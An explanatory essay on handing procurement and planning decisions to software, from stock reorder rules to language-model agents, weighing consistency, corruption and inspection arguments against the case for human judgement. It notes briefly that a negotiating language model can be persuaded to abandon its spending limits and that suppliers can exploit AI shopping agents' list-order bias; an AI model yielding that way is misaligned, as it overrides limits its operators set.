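# AI software in purchasing and planning decisions, and who keeps the strategic judgement

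## What is handed over when software buys or plans

Procurement is deciding what an organisation will buy, from whom and on what terms. Public procurement alone makes up about 13% of GDP in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *AI in public procurement*. Planning is estimating what the organisation will need and setting budgets, stock levels and schedules to match. Firms and governments have used software for both for decades. This software now ranges from programs that reorder a product when stock runs low to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer requests in ordinary language. In September 2025, Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement.

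### The steps of a decision

A purchase has roughly seven steps. The buyer sets a goal, gathers information, lists the options, predicts how each would turn out, chooses, carries out the choice and later reviews the result. Planning has the same steps, except that the planner carries out the choice by issuing a budget or schedule instead of placing an order. In practice, organisations return to earlier steps or skip some, and few hospitals list their options before reordering a familiar product. Separating the steps is still useful because software can take over one without the others. Delegation means letting software settle a step, whether or not a person signs afterwards. Decision support means that software informs or recommends while a person makes the choice.

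The standard vocabulary comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each class, so a system might collect data with no human help but leave the selection entirely to a person. Automation, they wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their criteria for how much to automate therefore begin with the effects on the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill, followed by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The model has no separate class for setting the goal or reviewing the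 result, which is a gap for anyone applying it to purchasing.

Organisations may also hand steps to software in groups. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that people do by hand, do with AI's help, or leave to AI in unbroken runs. Their data support the model's prediction that AI steps cluster together. They studied jobs in general, and purchasing may differ. If it does not, a hospital that lets software predict demand will have some reason to let it list the options and choose as well, because stopping for a person between automated steps takes time.

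### Five degrees of delegation

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation back to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. At the lowest level the computer gives no assistance, and at the highest it decides everything and acts alone. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the scale to sort tools for exploring data and found only five of the ten levels. Five levels are enough for purchasing too, and a hospital that buys examination gloves by the box can illustrate all of them.

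At the lowest level of delegation, the software only reports information. It might show that 2,900 boxes are in stock and 200 are used each day. A buyer still calls suppliers, guesses delivery times, makes the decision, and sends the order.

At the next degree, the software makes recommendations. It forecasts next month's use, lists three suppliers with an expected price and delivery date for each, and marks one as the recommended choice. The buyer can see the lower-ranked suppliers and can change the recommendation, which is called an override.

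At the third degree, the software prepares a complete order and places it in the buyer's queue for her to approve or refuse. She does not see the other suppliers unless she looks for them, so although the choice is formally hers, the software has already determined the options.

At the fourth degree, the software sends the order at six in the evening unless somebody stops it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) distinguishes a person "on the loop", who could veto the action but does not, from a person "off the loop", whom the system informs after it has acted. In both cases the purchase goes ahead if nobody intervenes, but a person on the loop can cancel the glove order before it is sent, while a person off the loop may have to return the delivery.

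At the fifth degree the software orders gloves and nobody looks at individual orders. A manager may read a quarterly total.

| Step | Reports | Recommends | Prepares and waits | Acts unless stopped | Acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person, once, in advance |
| Gather information | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |
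| List options | Person | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Predict results | Person | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Choose | Person | Person | Person accepts or refuses one order | Software, subject to objection | Software |
| Carry out | Person | Person | Software, after approval | Software | Software |
| Review | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person, from totals, if at all |

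A person sets the goal in every column, but at the fifth degree that person may have entered it years ago and since left the hospital. Nothing in the daily running of the system gives anyone a reason to review the target.

The software's capability does not determine how much the hospital delegates to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can vary without changing the system's capability. A hospital can limit a very strong model to making recommendations and let a thirty-line program place orders unsupervised. The scope of the task matters just as much. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), citing work from 2025, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, but full autonomy on such scales means performing all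 tasks without oversight. Ordering one product from approved suppliers below a spending ceiling is a much narrower task, and simple stock programs have done it for a long time.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest kind follows fixed rules. A typical stock rule places an order when the number of boxes falls to a reorder point:

reorder point = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

If the hospital uses 200 boxes a day, delivery takes ten days and the safety stock is 600 boxes, it reorders when stock falls to 2,600. Somebody has to supply each of these numbers, and the rule fails when one is no longer accurate. If delivery slips to twenty days, the hospital runs out after thirteen, a week before the lorry arrives. Rules can also produce a risk score, which expresses the chance of a bad outcome. *Implementing the OECD Recommendation on Public Procurement in OECD and Partner Countries*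 describes a Korean system that applies a formula to bid prices, the number of participants and the method of competition to estimate whether bidders have colluded. A score above the threshold is a sign that officials should collect more information on the procurement.

An optimiser searches possible combinations for the one that does best on a stated objective within stated limits. Suppose the hospital needs 60,000 boxes, and supplier A charges €3.10 a box and supplier B €3.40. If the objective is to minimise cost, the optimiser buys everything from A for €186,000. If the hospital adds a limit that no supplier may provide more than 60%, it buys 36,000 boxes from A and 24,000 from B for €193,200. The extra €7,200 is the price of not depending on one supplier, and the optimiser can't determine whether that is worth paying unless somebody has already put a value on it. Optimisers typically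 fail when someone leaves something important out of the problem, even if the solution is excellent for the problem as stated.

Statistical predictors use patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown, such as next month's demand or a supplier's chance of failing. They need a good record of those cases and a clear statement of what to estimate. Ukraine's public procurement system uses one to predict the correct product code for a purchase. The OECD also cites researchers who detected collusion in auctions with an accuracy of 81–95%, and a study of 119,000 Hungarian tenders in which adding the text of the tender documents raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. Most of the auctions flagged by an accurate predictor can still be honest. If 50 auctions in 1,000 are rigged and a predictor is right nine times in ten on rigged and honest auctions alike, it flags 45 rigged auctions and 95 honest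 ones, so about two in three flags are wrong. That is a good reason to treat a score only as grounds for a closer look. Predictors also fail when the future stops resembling the record, as a forecast of demand for gloves based on ordinary years would in an epidemic.

Language models need instructions in ordinary language and the documents relevant to the task. Korea uses one, alongside other types of AI, to draft requests for proposals, which tell suppliers what a public body wants to buy. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that the system cut preparation time by 70% and achieved 99.9% compliance with procurement regulations. Compliance is a narrow test, since a request can meet every regulation and still specify the wrong product. The best-known error is hallucination, in which the model presents a made-up statement as fact, such as that a supplier holds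 a safety certificate when it does not. A careful reader may catch this error in a draft.

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as placing orders, over many steps, so the same error can lead to a purchase before anyone reads the model's output. An agent must therefore also have permissions that set which accounts it may use, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In practice the four kinds mix. An agent might read a predictor's forecast, run an optimiser on it and follow a fixed spending rule, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which part produced a bad order.

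### Strategic judgement and routine choice

Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, and so what to do given a prediction. Economists have a formula that separates it from prediction. In the optimiser's €7,200 example, a predictor can estimate how likely factory A is to close, but somebody must still decide how much a hospital should pay to protect itself against a closure.

Strategic judgement is the part of this that involves choosing the goals, options and trade-offs that later decisions take as given. Examples include deciding whether to hold a six-month reserve of gloves, rely on a single country's factories, or cut glove use instead of buying more. Choosing which of three approved suppliers gets this week's order is routine, because somebody has already answered the strategic questions.

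The amount of money involved is a poor guide to whether a decision is routine or strategic. A very large order can be routine if it repeats last year's terms, while a single setting can determine thousands of later orders. The 600 boxes of safety stock in the reorder rule are such a setting. Choosing that number means judging how bad it would be to run out. Whoever entered it made that strategic judgement, perhaps without noticing, or perhaps accepted the vendor's default. Routine choices can also add up to a strategic result that nobody chose. If the software picks the cheapest supplier every week for three years and the other suppliers leave the market, the hospital becomes dependent on one firm.

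### How far adoption has gone

Official surveys provide a rough picture of how many firms use AI but little information about how much they delegate to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts AI adoption in the United States at about 18% of firms as of April 2026. The paper also reports that larger firms use AI more, and that weighting by employment raised the share to 32% between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that use AI, 45% (about 8% of all firms) reported using it for strategy and business development, second only to sales and marketing at 52%. Sourcing, production and distribution were among the functions where AI was least common.

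The 45% does not show how much businesses relied on AI, because the U.S. Census Bureau's questionnaire asked only whether they had used it in each function in the last six months. A manager who had a model tidy up a strategy paper could truthfully answer yes. The most common tasks for generative AI, which produces text and other content, were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and document analysis (47%), which suggests this kind of use. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only augmented their workers' tasks. Although about 117,000 businesses answered, the response rate was only around 10%, and those that answered may differ from those that did not.

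In the European Union, the share of companies using AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. The European figure excludes firms with fewer than ten employees (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025), while the American survey includes them, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Governments appear much further ahead in adopting AI, partly because the OECD counts a country if any part of its central government uses AI in internal processes. It found such use in 31 of 36 countries (86%) in 2025, up from 23 of 33 in 2023. Only 13 of the 36 used AI to support policymaking, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Germany and the United States did not take part. There is little evidence on the review step, as only 10 of the 36 countries reported measuring any impact of their AI systems,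 financial or otherwise.

The OECD's 2024 survey of 40 governments found that half used "innovative technologies" for procurement planning and strategy, and 13% used them for inventory and logistics. The category includes cloud storage and ordinary data analytics, so these figures are at best upper limits for AI use. A 2023 study that the OECD cites mapped the AI functions that procurement platforms offer. It found that 54% were for planning and the period before a tender, 31% for tendering and 4% for the supply phase. These shares describe the functions available rather than how much they are used, and the OECD considers AI use in public purchasing bodies to be fairly immature.

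These surveys probably miss a good deal of older delegation. The OECD's *Glossary for the 2024 Survey on Public Procurement* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Few managers would think to report a reorder rule from the 1990s under that definition, even if it has ordered gloves without supervision ever since.

People disagree about how much of this work organisations should hand over to software. Some think software should decide wherever it gets better results than people do, within limits that people set. Others think software should predict and people should judge, because a forecast cannot determine what an outcome is worth. A third group thinks people will not keep that judgement for long, because those who approve decisions come to accept whatever the software recommends, so the software ends up deciding.

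## The case for letting software decide

The oldest argument for delegating decisions to software is that people often reach different answers from the same facts, while a formula gives the same answer every time. Psychologists have collected evidence on this for seventy years, most of it outside purchasing.

### Consistency

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make a prediction from a file of information. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and forms an opinion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed formula combines the information. People may still supply some of that information. For example, a buyer can visit a factory and rate it out of ten, and the formula then determines how much the rating counts.

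Meehl drew on about 20 studies. In 1996, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 and found that the mechanical method almost always matched or beat the clinical one. Grove and colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which pools the results of those studies, in 2000. In the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinical method.

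Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, report that algorithms were more accurate than people in about half of several hundred contests and roughly level with them in the others. They count the ties as wins for the algorithms, which cost less to run. That is fair for an insurer with thousands of files, but less so for an organisation that would have to build a system for a few purchases a year.

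The few tests on purchasing support the same conclusion. *Electronic decision support for procurement management* (2003) compared purchasing managers, first-year students and a formula at judging how likely real purchases were to run into problems. The formula did best, and experienced managers did no better than the students. In a follow-up, *The myth of purchasing professionals' expertise* (2004), experts got worse as their experience grew. *Operational risk assessments by supply chain professionals* (2013) tested 234 professionals and found that specialised expertise made them more certain but, on balance, no more accurate. Yet 78% of managers in experiments described in *Five counterintuitive findings in IT-purchasing* (Snijders and Tazelaar, 2005) agreed that experienced managers get better at recognising purchases likely to go wrong. Most of this research covers IT purchases in the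 Netherlands, and the results may not apply to medicines or steel.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offered an explanation in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements. Noise is the unwanted variation among them. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, gives the formula that connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

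The formula holds because each error is the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average zero, so the terms that multiply the two cancel when the squared errors are averaged. Suppose a hospital asks its buyers how many days one delivery will take. Their guesses average two days too low, with a standard deviation of six days, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A rule whose estimate is always four days too low has a mean squared error of 4² + 0² = 16. The rule has twice the bias but is much more accurate, and it would remain more accurate until its bias passed the square root of 40, or about 6.3 days.

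An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving several people the same case and comparing their answers. Kahneman and colleagues did this at two financial firms, with about 70 and 50 professionals. They divided the difference between each pair of valuations by the pair's average, so that $600 and $1,000 give 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. People who score written applications, a task similar to assessing bids, also disagree a good deal. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals.

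Another way to reduce noise is to average several people's guesses. If three buyers guess independently, the noise term falls from 36 to 12 and the error of their average falls to 16, the same as the rule's. A fourth buyer brings it down to 13. The hospital then pays four people to do one person's work, which is why few organisations do this for ordinary orders. In the 2004 purchasing experiments, the best predictions came from combining the formula with the average expert, so the experts knew something that was not in the formula.

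Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects more fundamentally that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that statistical methods win almost by definition under those rules of evaluation. Such an evaluation gives little credit to a buyer who is good at noticing the one supplier unlike the others. Prediction is also only one step of a decision. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out, in a discussion of medicine, that more accurate predictions do not by themselves show that doctors who follow guidelines decide better than doctors who use their own judgement. The error formula also treats a guess that is four days too low the same as one that is four days too high, although only the low guess may leave a hospital without gloves.

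Supporters can reply that much purchasing resembles Meehl's problems, because organisations buy the same things repeatedly and keep records. They can also include the cost of running out of stock in the objective the software optimises. Where records are thin, Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule", which takes six to eight variables that plainly bear on the outcome, gives them equal weight, and adds or subtracts each depending on whether it obviously raises or lowers the outcome. To estimate a supplier's chance of failing, for example, the rule would add debts and subtract cash. Such rules are often about as accurate as models fitted to past outcomes. But in the same article, Kahneman and colleagues concede that algorithms suit decisions with several dimensions less well, and that managers should be able to override them in clear-cut cases, so Recht's point stands for unusual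 purchases.

The research behind this argument concerns formulas, so the argument also needs care when the software is a language model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers repeatedly at a setting that allows some randomness. On average, they changed about 14% of their verdicts. Models built only to return decisions are more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to five such models; four repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96%. But a consistent model can still be biased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), one of these decision models, Jev 1.13, repeated about 98% of its verdicts on a plain rerun but kept only 78% when the test added a claim about what most people preferred.

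In two studies of stock ordering, language models' orders varied much less than people's. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), the models had to order before they knew the demand, and their orders clustered near the most profitable quantity. In the simulated supply chains of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), the models repeated a well-known human mistake, the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a firm is from the final customer. The lower variation is a gain in both cases, but in the second, every firm using the model would make the same mistake.

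### Corruption

An official can sell a decision when the rules leave her a choice and she cares about something other than the best purchase. Suppose a contract would bring a firm €200,000 in profit. If auditors have a 5% chance of catching the official, and she would then lose €1 million in salary, pension and fines, taking a bribe costs her €50,000 on average. Any payment between €50,000 and €200,000 leaves both of them better off.

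Governments usually respond to bribery with more audits or harsher penalties, which make it riskier for an official to take a bribe. Delegating the decision to software removes the official's power to sell a contract. If a published formula ranks the bids, the official cannot promise a result, and the formula has no personal interest in who wins. Albania's government used this argument for its AI minister.

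People still provide the formula's inputs. Suppose supplier A scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, while B scores 70 and 85. A wins by 78 points to 76 if price counts for 60%, but B wins by 77.5 to 75 if price counts for half. Anyone who can set the weights after seeing the bids can therefore choose the winner. Publishing the weights in advance prevents this, but an official can still write a specification that only one factory meets, give a friend's product a generous quality score, or declare an emergency and bypass the system. After the award, someone also has to decide whether to accept a poor delivery.

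Critics therefore expect bribes to move to the people who can alter the software. The bribes might also grow, because such a person influences thousands of awards instead of one. And if the software is a language model, a seller may not need to bribe anybody. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested AI shopping agents and found that being first on the list raised a product's chance of selection by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by about 35 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models have since replaced both, and online shopping differs from tendering, but a supplier who learns of such a bias can exploit it without breaking a law.

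Supporters answer that a few people with access to one system are easier to watch than hundreds of officials with discretion. A change to the weights leaves a record, and a buyer can shuffle the bids and run the ranking again. This works if somebody outside the purchasing department controls the record. If the same minister appoints the officials, the technicians and the auditors, software mainly reduces the number of people he has to corrupt. The theory gives us good reason to expect less petty bribery when contracts are awarded, but we can't tell from it whether corruption falls overall.

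### Attention

Firms accept many small contracts on the supplier's terms because staff time is expensive. Suppose a buyer spends one day, at a cost of €400, negotiating a contract and typically saves 3%. Negotiation is worthwhile only if the contract is worth more than €13,333, so a sensible firm will sign an €8,000 contract as it stands and give up the €240 saving. If software can negotiate the same 3% for €10, the threshold falls to €333. On 4,000 contracts of €8,000, the firm would save €960,000 and spend €40,000 on negotiation. Walmart has automated negotiations with some of its suppliers.

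This is probably the most persuasive argument for delegation, because without software these contracts often wouldn't be negotiated at all. Software can therefore be worth using even if it negotiates worse than a good buyer.

Language models can at least reach agreements. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for the product but the seller did not, and they bargained over quantity and payment. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the available gains before accounting for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21–34% of the possible gains to delay, depending on how patient the parties were. The loss may be much smaller in practice if a round takes seconds instead of a week.

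Liang and Xu also found that the choice of model vendor had a large effect on who got the gains. That matters because a lower price for the buyer is mostly a loss for the supplier. Suppliers can buy negotiating software too, or raise their opening prices, so the 3% saving may shrink as more firms automate. A language model can also be persuaded to abandon its limits. For this reason, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a simulated shop, uses a fixed program to decide what prices the simulated suppliers accept. The language model only writes the messages. A firm can protect its own spending limits in the same way.

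Small purchases may also get little attention because they need little. Snijders and Tazelaar analysed 2,236 Dutch IT purchases and found that, after accounting for differences such as product complexity, large investments in planning and contracting did not prevent problems. But their study measured problems more than prices, and at €10 a contract even a small saving is enough.

Checking the software's decisions is a harder problem. *Flowr* (2026) claims that its system for supermarket chains takes over choices between suppliers that used to require significant effort from staff, yet the system still shows each purchase order to a person for approval. If that person costs €50 an hour and spends ten minutes on each order, approval adds about €8 to the €10 cost of the negotiation. That is affordable for an €8,000 contract but not worth it for a €400 one. Supporters would rather set a spending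 ceiling and check a sample, which is cheaper but leaves most orders unchecked.

### Inspection

When software decides tenders, an inspector can check it for bias against foreign firms by rerunning every decision from the past year with the bidder's nationality changed. If a foreign firm that loses a tender suspects an official of the same bias, the official may sincerely deny it and still be wrong, and the inspector can't run the same test because the official would remember the original decision.

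*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) developed this argument for discrimination law. Human decisions are often so ambiguous that a court struggles to establish whether anyone discriminated. With an algorithm, somebody has to specify what it should pursue, which exposes trade-offs between competing values. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), by the same researchers, argues that this specificity gives people more ways to examine a decision. The hospital that limited any glove supplier to 60% of its order can see that the limit costs €7,200, while a buyer who simply prefers to spread her orders may never work out what that preference costs.

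Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms, which many people regard as black boxes, are opaque by one measure, even mathematically. But they argue that an inspector can learn a lot from how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, without understanding every calculation. They add that the benefits are not automatic. A purchasing body would have to keep the software version, data and settings used for each award, and its contract with the vendor would have to give inspectors access.

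The test is less reliable with language models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added irrelevant changes in writing style to the material that models had to judge. The most robust model changed around 2% of its verdicts under each single type of change, but a Llama model changed 12% under one of them. So if a tender result flips when the inspector changes the bidder's nationality, it may have flipped by chance. She can check by running each version a hundred times and comparing how often the firm wins. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, similarly argues that people can decide when to distrust a model because they can measure its uncertainty. An official's uncertainty is much harder to measure. Still, rerunning a tender only shows how the software treated the bids, not whether the hospital should have bought the product.

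### What would refute it

The arguments for delegation can be tested. The consistency argument would fail on routine orders, where its supporters think it strongest, if buyers did better than software in a trial that assigned real purchases to one or the other at random and counted everything, including shortages and the cost of the system. The corruption argument would fail if prices and the share of contracts with only one bidder stayed the same after software took over the ranking, or if the savings were lost again in emergency purchases and contract changes. The case for using software on small contracts would be weakened if suppliers raised their opening prices by as much as the software saves. Researchers could test the claim about inspection by planting the same unfair preference in a program and in the instructions to a group of officials, then asking auditors to find both. If the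 auditors did no better with the program, even with full access, the ability to rerun it would be of little use.

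## The case for leaving judgement to people, and the doubt that they keep it

Even with a perfect record of past demand, a hospital deciding how many gloves to order must also judge how much worse it is to run out than to have boxes left over. Some economists and strategy scholars therefore want software to make the predictions and people to make the judgements.

### One forecast, several orders

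Operations researchers have a standard formula for a product that a buyer orders once per period. Suppose each box the hospital lacks costs it €9 in emergency purchases and delayed treatment, and each box left over costs €1 in storage and waste. Another box is worth ordering as long as the expected saving on shortages is larger than the expected cost of a surplus. If F is the probability that demand will not exceed the order, the buyer should stop where

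(1 − F) × shortage cost = F × surplus cost

which rearranges to

F = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

With costs of 9 to 1, F is 0.9, so the hospital should order up to the 90th percentile of demand, which demand will exceed one time in ten. Suppose the software forecasts demand as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 boxes and a standard deviation of 200. The order is 1,000 + 1.28 × 200, or about 1,256 boxes. A manager who thinks a shortage and a surplus are equally bad should order 1,000.

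| Cost of a missing box compared with a spare one | Percentile of demand | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 1,000 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 1,135 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 1,256 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 1,465 |

The forecast is the same in every row, so the order changes only with the judgement. If the true costs are 9 to 1 and a wrong judgement leads the hospital to order 1,000 boxes instead of 1,256, shortages and surpluses will cost it an average of €798 per period instead of €351.

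### Whether cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) assumes that people have to spend time working out what each action would be worth in each situation, whereas textbook decision theory assumes they already know. In the paper's example, a bank faced with a card payment that might be fraudulent has to work out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief.

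A small version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why they expect judgement to gain value. A hospital can renew its contract with the usual supplier, which is worth 100 whatever happens, or switch to a new one. The winter is equally likely to be ordinary or to bring an epidemic. In each kind of winter, the new supplier would be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability until somebody works out which. The new supplier is worth 90 on average, so the hospital renews. A perfect forecast of the winter would not change that decision, because the new supplier would still be worth 90 on average in either kind of winter.

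With judgement but no forecast, the hospital switches only if the new supplier is better in both kinds of winter, which happens one time in four, and the average result rises to 115. With both, it switches whenever the new supplier suits the coming winter, and the average rises to 130. Judgement adds 15 without the forecast and 30 with it.

Agrawal and colleagues show that this does not always hold. If judgement takes so long that the delay outweighs the gain, nobody bothers with it and the forecast is worthless again. If judgement is very quick, judgement and the forecast become substitutes at the margin, because a manager who can work out in advance what to do in every situation has less need to know which one is coming.

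The glove order doesn't fit the argument well. If a better forecast halves the standard deviation to 100 boxes, the cost of wrongly ordering 1,000 falls from €447 to €223 per period. With a perfect forecast, everyone would order exactly what they needed, and the 9-to-1 ratio would no longer matter. Likewise, the bank wouldn't need to weigh its two possible mistakes if it knew which payments were fraudulent. So better prediction raises the value of judgement mainly where knowing the future still leaves the right action unclear, as in the choice of supplier, and can lower it for routine stock.

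Agrawal and colleagues also take the unusual view that people would keep the situations that are neither common nor extremely rare. Software can handle common situations because somebody already knows the best response, and the rarest ones because nobody can predict them well enough to improve on a fixed default. Those in between arise too seldom for anyone to have written instructions, but software can recognise them. On this account, a hospital would automate its weekly glove order and its standing emergency reserve, and leave a person to deal with the merger of two suppliers.

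The model also implies that a fixed price works well when the buyer can specify in advance what the supplier should do in each situation. When the supplier has to use judgement, the buyer does better to reimburse the supplier's costs, since in the model a supplier on a fixed price makes no effort to judge. Better prediction could therefore lead to more fixed-price contracts if it lets buyers write more instructions, or to more cost-reimbursement contracts if it reveals more situations that need judgement.

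### War as a hard case

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, apply this economics to war, where data are often poor and goals contested. They conclude that armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define in advance what they want. Machines have the advantage when both conditions hold, as in logistics and administration, and people have it when neither does, as in strategy and command. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines should work together. The most dangerous combination is a clear goal with sparse data, because a machine will pursue the goal efficiently using bad predictions.

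Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many logistics tasks, civilian as well as military, to be fully automated, so the case for human judgement doesn't extend to having people approve every glove order. They also explain why delegation can shift power within an organisation. If managers can specify a judgement in advance, one person at the top can apply it to thousands of cases, but more junior staff have to judge when the right answer depends on local detail. For instance, a hospital group could set one shortage cost for gloves in all its hospitals, but a ward nurse knows which patients react to latex.

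Another part of their argument fits purchasing less well. An enemy facing an AI system that solves one problem well will try to change the problem. Suppliers do this too, but courts and contracts restrain them. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it operates among supportive institutions that war may lack. In ordinary years a hospital has those institutions, including enforceable contracts and reliable product codes. Purchasing becomes much more like war when sellers default and governments block exports, as may happen in an epidemic.

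### Theories about what has not happened yet

Strategy is harder still to automate if the best option has never been tried. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory of what causes what and act on it before the evidence exists. They present this as a reply to Daniel Kahneman, whom they quote as writing in 2018, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible".

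Felin and Holweg's central idea is "data-belief asymmetry", which means holding a belief more firmly than the existing data justify. They argue that new knowledge depends on this asymmetry, although psychologists usually treat it as a bias. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought human flight was impossible. In 1903 Samuel Langley's flying machine failed publicly, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

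LeConte's data on birds pointed to weight as the obstacle to flight, and data on more birds would only have strengthened the correlation. Anyone who had matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up on flight. A causal theory of flight was useful because it suggested which experiments to run, and those experiments produced new data.

A hospital might face a small version of this problem if it considered replacing the disposable gowns it imports with washable ones. Its purchasing records contain only disposables, so a predictor trained on them would forecast next year's demand for disposables. A manager who suspects that staff wear most gowns for short, low-risk visits can test washable ones on two wards.

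Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be right. This is a serious weakness, because many inventors were just as confident and wrong, and a board has to tell which are right before it funds them. Their unqualified claim that a language model cannot solve new problems has also become less convincing as models have improved. Software can also run experiments, since an AI agent with a budget could order 50 washable gowns and compare the results. Their remaining argument is that somebody has to choose which of countless possible trials is worth the money, and that past data are a poor guide to that choice. Whether software can choose well is an open question.

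### Deciding and choosing

The economists' division of work rests on a comparison of costs and abilities, which could change. Joseph Weizenbaum, an American computer scientist, had a more fundamental objection. According to SSRC's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated deciding, a computation that people can program, from choosing, the product of judgement, which can include emotions and other things that don't reduce to numbers. He concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

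In the glove example, calculating the 90th percentile is deciding, but settling on the 9 to 1 ratio is choosing, because it means weighing a patient's delayed operation against money. Weizenbaum's objection didn't depend on computers staying primitive. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes he was willing to grant that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself.

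Weizenbaum also had reason to worry about how readily people credit machines with understanding. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Angus (1979) recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, but many people took it for a general solution to understanding language.

Weizenbaum explains why people should keep the choice. The argument that they will lose it anyway has four steps: organisations write their costs into software, review becomes routine, people's skill fades, and rivals who skip the review gain an advantage.

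### Costs go into the software

Once the hospital has entered 9 to 1, the software calculates every later order from that ratio. If an epidemic then makes a missing box 99 times as costly as a spare one, the hospital should order 1,465 boxes even if expected demand stays the same. But the software will keep ordering 1,256, which leaves the hospital running a risk that no one there chose.

Supporters of the division reply that other people can at least see a written cost and object to it. The hospital can also set the number to expire, after which the software stops ordering until a named person confirms it again. This is a good answer as long as that person thinks about the number each time, but if she renews it every year without looking, the hospital gains little more than a record of her approval.

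### Review becomes routine

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that when designers automate everything they can in an industrial plant, the operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

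Managers install a computer in a plant because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only consider whether the result looks acceptable. Better displays would not remove this difficulty. Bainbridge calls such checking an "impossible task". She adds that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. In purchasing, software might move orders from a failing supplier to a second one, so that the shelves stay full until the second supplier reaches its limit.

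*AI and the ironies of automation* applies her points to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. The comparison is fair but imperfect, because a glove order can usually wait an hour, unlike a problem in a pressurised reactor. In an office, the number of orders is more likely to overwhelm the reviewer than their speed is.

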